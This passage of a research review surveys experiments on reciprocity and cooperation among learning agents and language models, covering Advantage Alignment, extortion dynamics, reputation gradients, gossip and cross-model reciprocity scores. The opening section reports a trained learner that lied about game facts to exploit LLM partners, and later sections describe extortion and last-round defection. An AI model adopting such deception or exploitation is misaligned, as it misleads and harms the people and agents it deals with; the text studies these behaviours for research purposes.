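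The learner lied as part of its method. In recorded games, it misstated which hand beats which, claimed to be the player who valued the coins more, and asked for them on that basis. Both OpenAI models accepted such a claim. In its recorded game, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying.

Under the game's rules, this lie hurts the partner far more than it benefits the liar. If a player with the losing hand cooperates, it gets 0 points and its partner gets 100. If it openly asks for everything, it gets 5 and its partner gets 50. If it lies and persuades its partner to ask for nothing, it gets 10 and its partner gets 0.

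When the opponent was a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. This held on average over six opponents. This result is much better evidence than a match against a constant defector, because the learner was free to discover any strategy that increased its reward.

The Advantage Alignment agents had each trained on Trust-and-Split for about 48 hours on a high-end graphics chip, while GPT-OSS-120B had no such training and ran at its low reasoning setting. The comparison shows that a larger general-purpose model can be easy to exploit, but it doesn't show how a model with equal practice under another training method would do.

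It was also fairly easy to make cooperation the better strategy in this game, because greed gains so little that even weak retaliation can outweigh the gain. A small weakness would also be hard to see in the learner's average score. For example, if the learner can tell which round is the last, its best plan against exact tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and be greedy in the tenth. That would raise its average from 50 points a round to only 50.25.

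Because the Advantage Alignment agents did not learn during this test, it does not show whether they would keep retaliating if ordinary training continued. Two agents that always cooperate with each other get no practice at responding to greed, so they could lose the habit of retaliating without any effect on their points.

### Runs that failed

Advantage Alignment did not always work. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight agents ended at the payoff for constant greed. A third agent in Split No-Comm drifted slightly below the maximum, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable.

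Because of these failures, the 86% average for Split No-Comm mostly reflects a mix of successful and failed runs, rather than a typical agent that cooperates 86% of the time. Two greedy agents and six perfect cooperators would average about 91% of the cooperative payoff.

Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a mismatch between the software that generates the replies and the software that trains the model. The two came to assign different probabilities to the same text. This led to poor updates, and the models' language degraded until they often failed to follow the required answer format.

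The six opponents in the exploiter test were the agents that had earned the highest joint payoffs. A designer could select agents the same way before deployment, since a greedy agent is easy to spot from its score when it plays against a copy of itself. But the test shows only that the successful agents resist exploitation, and the results come from one model family, Qwen-2.5.

### Two players and known rewards

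The update uses the partner's advantage, so the designer has to know the partner's rewards during training. Once trained, the model needs only what it sees in the conversation. Those rewards are easy to obtain when a model plays copies of itself. It would be much harder to continue training against another company's agent, whose gains the designer may not be able to observe. Morri and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by estimating its partner's gains from its own Q-function, but they tested it on small games without language models.

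The language-model experiments also have only two players. For larger groups, the formula adds up the other players' present advantages and multiplies the sum by the agent's recent gains. Duque and colleagues tried this with small networks in a seven-player version of Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish agent trained for a billion steps scores 1, their agent averaged 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94. They chose the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

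Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied the same formula to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors. Companies could spend money to reduce climate risk, which benefits everyone. Under the original settings, even extremely strong incentives for investors to favour greener companies made almost no difference, so there was little sign of a dilemma. After the researchers made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than the selfish learners and spent less on reducing the risk.

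With more than two players, however, the formula has a weakness as a reciprocity rule, because it keeps a single record of recent gains across all partners. If Carol harms me, my recent gains fall, and the update encourages me to harm Bob as well. This resembles the generalised reciprocity that Stevens and Duque describe, which can't single out an exploiter. A separate record for each partner would fix this, but the designer would first have to work out which player caused each gain or loss.

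## Reciprocity learned without an added reward

Advantage Alignment relies on a reciprocity term in the learning step. In three experiments from 2026, agents learned to return cooperation without such a term or an intrinsic reward. Whether this makes reciprocity signals unnecessary depends largely on the agents' partners. If some partners already return cooperation, an agent can learn from its own task reward that cooperating with them is worthwhile.

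### Training against varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Each network is a sequence model, which here means it reads the whole history of the current game before it chooses a move.

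A network played half its games against another learning network and half against a fixed program. Each program had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random. The network wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

Few random programs reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A player who cooperates here loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so by Wolfe and Plotkin's rule cooperation is beneficial only if the partner's reciprocity index is above 1/2. If the programs responded only to the network's last move, one in eight would exceed 1/2, and the average index across all programs would be 0. The network therefore has to learn to defect against most programs and cooperate with the few that cooperate in return.

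Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was a standard method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in past games, including its own moves. During play, the network simulates the next 15 rounds for each available move and adjusts its predicted odds of choosing one move over the other:

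new odds = predicted odds × e^(0.01 × difference in simulated return)

A difference of 10 points changes the odds by only about 10%. The network then retrains on the games it has played and repeats the process, so small changes can accumulate over 30 phases. Neither algorithm rewards the network for its partner's points or for reciprocating its partner's behaviour.

With both algorithms, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues plot the cooperation rates without listing them, but they report that two control experiments ended in mutual defection instead:

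- They removed the fixed programs, so each network trained only against another learning network.
- They told each network who its partner was, giving it a program's exact probabilities or a label for another learner.

The second control shows that varied partners aren't enough. A network that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for that case, so the pair ends up much like two selfish learners. Without the label, the network has to respond to its partner's behaviour, and it applies the skill it learned against the programs in its games with other learners.

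### How extortion can lead to cooperation

The explanation that Weis and colleagues give starts with extortion. A player extorts its partner by making cooperation the partner's best option while keeping the larger share of the gains. Suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperated and never after its partner defected. With the payoffs above, the long-run averages are:

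| Partner's rate of cooperation | Extorter's rate | Extorter's points per round | Partner's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The partner does best by always cooperating, although it then earns half as much as the extorter. The extorter earns more than the 1 point it would get from full mutual cooperation. The extorter's reciprocity index is 0.8, so extortion in this example is a stingy form of reciprocity. Any index between 0.5 and 1 would have a similar effect, and the extorter's share grows as the index falls toward 0.5.

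Extortion works only on a partner that adapts, since a constant defector leaves the extorter with nothing. Weis and colleagues tested the link between adaptation, extortion and cooperation in three stages:

1. They trained a network only against the random programs. It learned to recognise how a program was playing and move towards the best reply within a single game, without any change to its weights.

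2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by taking advantage of how it adapted. The extorter earned about 1.25 points a round with A2C and about 0.9 with PPI.

3. They trained two extorters against each other. With PPI, each influenced the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then made both more cooperative from one game to the next.

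The PPI extorter earned more than its partner, but less than it would have earned under full mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues suggest that A2C may have found a better way to exploit its partner, or that the frozen PPI network may have been harder to exploit. The A2C extorter also played irregularly, so it may have learned something more complicated than the strategy in the table.

The 80% strategy helps to explain the third stage. If two players both use it, each returns less cooperation than it receives, so their rate of cooperation falls by a fifth every round. But each would gain by cooperating more. A player gives up 1 point for an extra act of cooperation and gets back 1.6 on average, because the partner returns it 80% of the time and each return is worth 2. If both respond to this incentive, they move towards full cooperation.

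In earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues, this process required two types of agent, one that learned quickly and one that learned slowly and shaped the other's learning. Here, each network does both. It adapts quickly within a game, which makes it open to extortion, while slower changes to its weights teach it to extort others. Partway through the mixed training, the networks tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later. They still defected heavily against programs that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

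### What the varied partners contribute

These results show that agents can learn to cooperate in this game without a reciprocity reward. Selfish training alone isn't enough, though, because the same networks defected when the programs were missing. Instead of adding a reward, the designer gives the network a random set of programs as partners. Nobody selected these programs for cooperation, but some of them return it, and the network learns from these that its partner's behaviour can depend on its own.

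Choosing partners has a practical advantage over many reciprocity rewards because the designer doesn't need to know the partner's rewards, but it may be harder in a larger game. In Cleanup, a player that moved at random would almost never clean the river in response to someone else's cleaning, so random programs would include very few reciprocators. The designer would need another way to produce varied partners.

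The cooperation may also be fragile. In the third stage, pairs of A2C extorters first moved towards cooperation, but some returned to mutual defection as training continued. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. These pairs also trained only against each other, without the fixed programs that give a network in the mixed training an incentive to keep adapting. A stricter test would be to freeze one of the final cooperative networks and train a new opponent to exploit it, because an adaptive network is open to extortion.

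The fixed length of the games is another reason for caution. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for networks this small to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable model could count the rounds and defect at the end.

They nevertheless expect the approach to suit large language models, which already adapt within a conversation and have learned from varied data. The models in the previous section learned greedy play through ordinary training, but they trained against current or earlier versions of themselves, so their results don't refute this expectation. The results do suggest that the ability to adapt is not enough if all the partners are learning much the same greedy strategy.

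### Reputation and the rules for judging it

The networks in this experiment learn about a partner by playing with it repeatedly, whereas in indirect reciprocity an agent has to rely on its partner's reputation. Lin and colleagues studied indirect reciprocity in a donation game. Each step pairs a donor with a recipient, and the donor sees the recipient's reputation and chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. In the main setting, the donor loses 1 point for a full gift and the recipient gains 10. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, also from 0 to 1, which future donors can see.

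The simplest rule for rating donors is image scoring, under which giving earns a good rating and refusing earns a bad one. A donor that refuses to help a known defector receives the same bad rating as one that refuses to help a cooperator, so donors damage their own reputations by punishing defectors. As with tit-for-tat, unconditional givers can then spread and leave the population open to defectors.

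Stricter norms also consider the recipient's reputation. Lin and colleagues use continuous versions of two of them, called simple standing and stern judging:

| Donor's choice | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to a recipient in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a recipient in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Gives to a recipient in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
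| Refuses a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging both allow a donor to refuse to help a defector without losing its good reputation. A donor that does help a defector keeps its good reputation under simple standing but loses it under stern judging.

### Calculating the value of a reputation

A gift may pay off only later, through a third player, so ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to detect its effect among everything else that changes the score. The reciprocity gradient, the method of Lin and colleagues, calculates the effect directly. It breaks the change in the agent's return into two parts:

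change in return = −cost × change in what I give + benefit × change in what others give me

The second part is itself a product of several effects:

change in the next donor's gift = change in my gift × effect of my gift on my rating × effect of that rating on my reputation × effect of my reputation on the next donor

Suppose I give 0.1 more and lose 0.1 points by doing so. My rating rises by 0.1, and half of that increase carries over to my reputation. The next donor gives 0.8 more for each unit of reputation, so my gain of 0.05 increases the gift I receive by 0.04. A full gift is worth 10 points, so I receive 0.4 more points and gain 0.3 overall.

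Under stern judging, however, giving more to a recipient in bad standing lowers my rating, so I lose both what I give and some of what others would have given me. An agent that follows the gradient therefore learns to give to some recipients and refuse others.

A full calculation includes longer chains too. An agent's reputation affects how the next donor treats it, which affects the rating it gives that donor, which affects how others treat that donor, and so on. The agent treats the whole episode as one long formula and uses automatic differentiation to work backwards from its final return, adding up the effects of every chain. It can improve its ratings of others in the same way, for example by rating a partner highly when a better reputation makes that partner more generous.

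For each other player, the agent fits two small networks to public observations, one to predict that player's gifts and one to predict its ratings. It then replays the recorded pairings with these models in place of the real players and follows the gradient of its own return.

### Results with a fixed population

The main test had three players: the learner, a conditional cooperator and a constant defector. The cooperator and the defector used fixed policies and rated donors by simple standing. The size of the cooperator's gift depended on the average of its own reputation and the recipient's. The cooperator gave 8% of the maximum when the average was 0.25, 50% when it was 0.5 and 92% when it was 0.75. To receive large gifts, the learner therefore had to earn a good reputation and give the cooperator one.

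Lin and colleagues set a full-cooperation reference of 2.25 points per interaction. This is what the learner earns if it and the cooperator always give fully to each other and it gives nothing to the defector. They compared the reciprocity gradient with three standard methods that learn from sampled returns:

| Method | Points per interaction | Share of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity gradient | 2.225 | 99% |
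| DPG | 1.81 | 80% |
| DDPG | 1.55 | 69% |
| TD3 | 1.54 | 69% |

With the gradient, the learner treated good and bad partners differently in all 20 runs, both when giving and when rating. With the other methods, the learner ended up giving the same amount and the same rating whatever it saw. Lin and colleagues describe this constant gift as near zero in one place and as full cooperation in another, so it's unclear how much the learner gave.

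The comparison also included LR2, a method by Ren and colleagues that builds reputation into the reward. In its published formula, with a weight *κ* below 1, the reward is:

LR2 reward = *κ* × task reward + (1 − *κ*) × reputation × task reward

Lin and colleagues used the default version of LR2 in the released code, which instead adds to the task reward 4 times the agent's reputation, a running average of the ratings it has received. LR2 also ended in a constant policy, so in this game the agent did not learn whom to help even with an explicit reward for reputation. Lin and colleagues object to this kind of reward in any case, because it builds in the value of a good reputation, which the agent is supposed to discover.

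The gradient worked less well in harder conditions. When the same players never met twice within an episode, its score fell from 99% of the reference to 79%, and its ratings became constant. Much of the original result therefore depended on repeated meetings, although indirect reciprocity is supposed to work without them. Against two stern judges, only 7 of 10 runs produced a policy that distinguished between recipients, even though the learner first played randomly for 100 episodes to learn how the judges behaved.

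### A best response to others' reciprocity

The population in these tests does not learn, and its cooperative member already responds to reputation. The reciprocity gradient therefore finds a best response to existing reciprocity. The method does nothing to prevent exploitation when that is the best response.

A test with a different cooperator, which responded to its own reputation but not the recipient's, suggests that this happened. The learner scored 104% of the reference with a constant gift, and TD3 and DDPG scored 105% and 106%. Lin and colleagues attribute these scores to constant cooperation, but a learner that always gave the maximum to both partners could earn at most 2 points per interaction, or 89% of the reference. The learner could reach 104% with a constant gift only if that gift was at most about a third of the maximum. All three learners were probably exploiting a partner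 that did not respond to their behaviour.

The paper reports a similar result in a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, where the learner sometimes defected against partners in good standing to get the highest payoff.

Reciprocity is harder to start when every player is still learning. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier study by Anastassacos and colleagues, in which learning agents played a donation game with public reputations. The agents did not learn to cooperate from scratch, but they did cooperate when the researchers either added agents with fixed strategies or gave each agent an intrinsic reward for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. That reward resembles the second half of the moral utility that Lu and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-4o. The study suggests that suitable partners can replace an added reward, but that a population of beginners may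 need one or the other.

### Gossip among language-model agents

Language models have already learned from human writing about trust and reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough for them to sustain indirect reciprocity without further training. They instructed each agent to maximise its own long-term points in a donation game where no pair met more than once. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did.

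In one condition, the agents had no way to share what they had seen. In the other, each recipient posted a public message about the donor, choosing from five tones that expressed different degrees of approval or disapproval. Donors could read the earlier messages before deciding whether to help. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
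|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, and developers have since released newer models.

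The change fits the incentives of the game. Suppose donors help only recipients who have never refused anyone. Players alternate between the two roles, so if I refuse now, I save the cost *c* but lose the benefit *b* in the next round, when I am the recipient. Helping is worthwhile if the next round counts at least *c*/*b* as much as the present one. Without gossip, future donors never learn that I refused, so I have no selfish reason to help.

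The models that Zhu and colleagues classed as reasoning models followed these incentives fairly closely. They cooperated more as future rounds counted for more, and mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, even when agents could gossip. Some of the chat models still helped in that game. As negative messages accumulated about a newcomer that always defected, agents became less willing to help it.

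Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could gossip only by sending a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Telling the agents that 1 was positive helped, but several models still cooperated less than they did with written messages. In the reciprocity-gradient experiments, the learner could work out what a numerical rating meant because the fixed players already used it consistently. A group of language models has no fixed players to learn from, but the models share a language in which praise and criticism already have meanings.

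No reward changed the agents during this experiment, so a designer can obtain reciprocal behaviour from some existing models just by letting them share reputations. But the models' earlier training used rewards and human examples, so the result doesn't show that reciprocity can develop without these. The cooperation also depended heavily on gossip, since six of the eight models never helped without it. The agents weren't trained on the points they earned, so it's unclear whether such training would strengthen their cooperation or make them greedier, as it did in the previous section's two-player games.

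## How far current language models reciprocate

The gossip experiments used language models as their developers had released them. Other researchers have tested such models in repeated games. Their results give designers a baseline for a reciprocity reward, which can only change what a model already does. Some models already reciprocate strongly and others hardly at all, but on the usual measure a model can appear to reciprocate when it is behaving consistently rather than responding to its partner.

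### Scores for 25 models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. The reciprocity scores come from ten of those games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt gave the rules in words, the history so far and the total number of rounds, usually ten. It labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, that changed between games.

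Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five games per pairing. Nine larger models played only the fixed programs, one game against each. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 of these programs, including ones that played tit-for-tat, always cooperated, always defected or chose at random.

Affonso calculates the same reciprocity index as Wolfe and Plotkin, but in percentage points, so Claude Opus 4.6's 88.3 is 0.88 on the scale used here. The table shows nine of the 25 models.

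| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Index | Partner's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 | Cooperate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 | Cooperate |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 | Cooperate |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 0.60 | Cooperate |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 0.49 | Alternate |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 0.32 | Alternate |
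| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.28 | Defect |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 | Defect |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 | Defect |

The last column follows from the two cooperation rates, assuming that the model responds only to its partner's last move and that the pair play a long prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Against GPT-4o Mini, a partner who always cooperates averages 2.02 points a round and one who always defects averages 1.73. A partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 2.12, because the model usually cooperates in the rounds when the partner defects. GPT-4o Mini therefore reciprocates to a fair degree, but a partner can still exploit it simply by alternating.

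Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, so it slightly rewarded defection. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected and barely responded to its partner's choices.

The larger models' scores are based on much less data. Opus 4.6's index comes from 648 moves in 72 games, compared with 3,951 moves in 439 games for GPT-4o Mini. The two groups of models also faced different partners, so small differences between the groups' scores are unreliable.

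### Forgiveness and the last round

Affonso calls Opus 4.6 a strict reciprocator and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, because the Gemini models cooperated after fewer than 3% of defections. By that threshold GPT-4.1 is a grudge-holder too, although Affonso lists it with the strict reciprocators.

He suggests that forgiving 4% to 9% of defections is enough to prevent permanent retaliation, but in a ten-round game it often would not be. Suppose one of two copies of Opus 4.6 defects by mistake in the first round, and each copy then answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives 4.5% of defections. The chance that neither forgives in the remaining nine rounds is 0.955⁹, or about 66%.

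However, these rates may understate how readily a model forgives a mistake. They pool responses to a cooperative partner's first defection with responses to the ninth defection in a row by a program that always defects. A sensible reciprocator would treat the two differently, and a single percentage can't show whether a model does.

Announcing which round is last also affects the scores. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round 9 and in none in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56% of games in round 9 and 57% in round 10. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games.

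Gemini 3 Pro's overall rate of returning cooperation, 77.5%, includes that last round. If its partners cooperated equally often in every round, its rate in the earlier rounds would be about 87%, much closer to Opus 4.6's 92.8%. Most of the gap between the two models' rates may therefore come from how they play the last round.

Affonso interprets Opus 4.6's behaviour as cooperation valued for its own sake, and points out that its written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round. He also accepts that the model may just not apply the argument for defecting at the end. The two explanations predict the same moves here, but they might predict different ones after further training on points, which would reward learning that argument.

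### Changes between releases

A model's successor may treat partners quite differently, and the changes don't always continue in one direction. The index for Google's Flash models rose from 0.06 in Gemini 2.0 to 0.43 in Gemini 2.5 and 0.83 in Gemini 3. The index for OpenAI's Mini models rose from 0.49 in GPT-4o to 0.57 in GPT-4.1, then fell to 0.08 in GPT-5. GPT-5.3 scored 0.32 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.60.

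All four of the larger Claude models scored between 0.80 and 0.88. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's practice of training models against a written set of principles may explain this consistency, but says that he can't identify the cause from his data. The developers' models also differ in size, training data and much else. Newer models have replaced many of those he tested, and these swings are a good reason not to assume that the replacements behave like their predecessors.

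### Responding to a partner or repeating oneself

An agent that cooperates after its partner cooperates may just be repeating its own last move. If both players cooperated in the previous round, the agent would cooperate again whether it was reciprocating or repeating itself.

To separate the two, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, looked at both players' previous moves. Suppose an agent cooperates at these rates:

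| Agent's last move | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Defected | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Reciprocity is the average effect of the partner's move, with the agent's own move held fixed:

reciprocity = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.4 − 0.1)] = 0.3

Persistence is the average effect of the agent's own move, with the partner's move held fixed:

persistence = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.1)] = 0.5

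This agent responds to its partner, but its own last move matters more. Tit-for-tat would have a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0.

The ordinary index can be far higher than 0.3 for the same agent. Suppose the two players made the same move in 90% of previous rounds, with mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally common. After rounds in which the partner cooperated, the agent had usually cooperated too, so its rate of cooperation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. After rounds in which the partner defected, the rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The index is therefore 0.70, and more than half of it comes from persistence.

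An agent that ignores its partner can also get a positive index. If it cooperates 75% of the time after its own cooperation and 25% of the time after its own defection, the same pattern of matching moves gives it an index of 0.40. Moves could match this often without reciprocity if, for example, the payoffs led both players to cooperate in some games and defect in others.

### Persistence in five models

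Han and colleagues had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. In the prompt, the researchers described a criminal interrogation and asked each player to keep its penalties low. They ran the experiment in five languages with ten penalty sizes, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

| Model | Persistence | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
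| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | −0.10 |

Persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five models, though only narrowly in Claude. Reciprocity was negative in Qwen, which was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Han and colleagues report a sixth model, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only in an appendix. Its reciprocity was also negative, at −0.17.

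Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies. Its index in Affonso's games was 0.63, well above its reciprocity of 0.24 here. Persistence may explain part of the gap, but the partners, the story and the instructions also differed.

Han and colleagues told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. The researchers suspect that Qwen took cooperation to mean helping the interrogator.

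Such a large effect can create persistence by itself. If half the players in a group cooperated at random 7.2% of the time and the other half 79.8%, regardless of earlier moves, a player who had just cooperated would probably belong to the more cooperative half. That player would cooperate again 74% of the time, while a player who had just defected would cooperate next 20% of the time. The difference between these rates, 0.54, is the group's persistence, and it is most of the 0.75 measured for Qwen. Much of Qwen's apparent habit may therefore be a fixed response to its instructions.

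High persistence also doesn't prove that a model ignores its partner. An agent that cooperates until its partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game, scores 0.5 for both persistence and reciprocity because it cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Yet its behaviour depends entirely on what its partner has done. After the first defection, it repeats its own move because it is still responding to that defection, which a measure based only on the previous round can't detect.

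Affonso's fixed programs partly control for the confound. The programs that always cooperate, always defect or play at random do so regardless of the model's moves, so a model that only repeated its own moves would play the same way against all three. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the larger Claude models always cooperated with the constant cooperator and cooperated much less with the constant defector, so they were clearly responding to their partners. However, most of the other programs react to the model's earlier moves, so persistence could still affect the exact value of the index.

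### The same game in larger or smaller numbers

Han and colleagues' experiment mainly tested whether the size of the penalties changes how models play. In the basic version, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same factor, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the incentives, so a player who cares only about the penalties should play the same way at every scale.

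All five models changed their behaviour across the ten factors. Grok's average cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. Much of the change came at factors of 1 or below, and the models didn't all move in the same direction.

When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more when told to be cooperative. Han and colleagues can't explain why. Small numbers may be unusual in the training data, or they may have less influence relative to the story and the instruction.

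The language of the prompt also made a difference. The Chinese and Arabic versions described the outcomes as penalties but told players to maximise their reward, and this inconsistency may partly explain the differences between languages. The wording within each language stayed the same as the penalties grew, so it can't explain the effect of the penalties' size.

A designer who trains a model on payoffs between 0 and 5 should therefore test it with other numbers before concluding that it has learned to reciprocate. The scale of the payoffs also affected the reciprocal reward of Zhou and colleagues by changing the reward's size, but here changing the numbers in the prompt was enough to change the behaviour.

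### Repetition compared with contracts and mediators

Reciprocity is only one way to make cooperation worthwhile. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play with several alternatives. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game.

In a single game with no further arrangement, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. This included Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it cooperated in the first round of all of Affonso's games. Whether Sonnet 4.5 cooperates first evidently depends on its instructions, on whether the game is repeated with the same partner, or on both.

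Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of arrangement:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners each round and see what their new partner did in recent rounds. In a fuller version they also see the records of their partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
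- Contracts: players can agree to pay one another depending on what each of them does.

A good mediator works like a reciprocator that can respond within the same round. It can cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, and defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone, so neither gains by staying out to exploit the other.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The models had to propose such mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

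The table shows scores averaged over all four games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
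| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the mixed population, contracts and mediation produced more cooperation on average than repetition, but the margins for repetition (±0.14) and mediation (±0.08) are wide, so the order of those two is uncertain. Selection almost eliminated the difference by reducing the share of less cooperative models. Repetition's score of 0.99 is more impressive because repetition needs no trusted mediator and no way to enforce payments.

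The simulation used selection rather than training, so it changed how common each model was but not how any model behaved. A population of learning models could develop strategies that none of the six originally played.

Scores under contracts were also unequal across models, so a high total can coexist with exploitation. In the mixed population, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, and in these games that surplus has to come from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

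### Why reputation did worse

Reputation was much less effective than repetition at encouraging cooperation, and a fuller record of a partner's past behaviour seemed to make it even less effective. When models had reputation information, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had just defected.

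These results are much weaker than those of the gossip experiments, where reputation raised cooperation in all eight models. One plausible reason is that gossip includes an explicit judgement, whereas a model given a list of past moves has to work out whether a defection was justified. The games and models also differed, so a direct comparison would require giving the same models both kinds of record in the same game.

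In *CoopEval*, models mostly gave their own gain as their reason for acting, even when they cooperated. They occasionally cited reciprocity in repeated games, but never in games with reputation. Models that cooperate for gain may stop when a partner can no longer affect their future, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the last rounds of Affonso's games.

### Measuring what a reward changes

None of these experiments varied a reward, so they can't show that a reward made Opus 4.6 reciprocate or that the lack of one made GPT-5 Nano defect. They are more useful as a baseline. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4o reciprocated less after the moral training than before it. A designer who measured only the trained model might have credited the training with reciprocity it had reduced.

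The choice of partner matters as much as comparing the model before and after training. Suppose a reward leaves a model's reciprocity at 0.3 but raises its persistence from 0.1 to 0.5. If the model plays copies of itself and their moves match 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, its index rises from 0.38 to 0.70. The reward would seem to have nearly doubled the model's reciprocity when it had only increased its persistence.

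A partner that moves at random avoids this error. Its last move is unrelated to the model's, so persistence adds nothing to the index on average. But random partners can't show whether cooperation survives an exploiter. To test that, a designer could freeze the trained model and train an opponent against it, as Piche and colleagues did with their Advantage Alignment agents. Affonso's programs include no opponent of this kind, and the 13 strategies he lists for the cooperation games don't include alternation, the best reply to GPT-4o Mini.

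The models in these three studies also kept the same weights throughout, so their scores don't predict how they would behave if training on points continued. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, such training made every model greedy. To isolate the effect of a reciprocity reward, a designer would need to train two copies of one model on the same games for the same time, adding the reward for only one. Testing both copies during training, with several payoff scales and no announced last round, would show whether any difference between them lasts.

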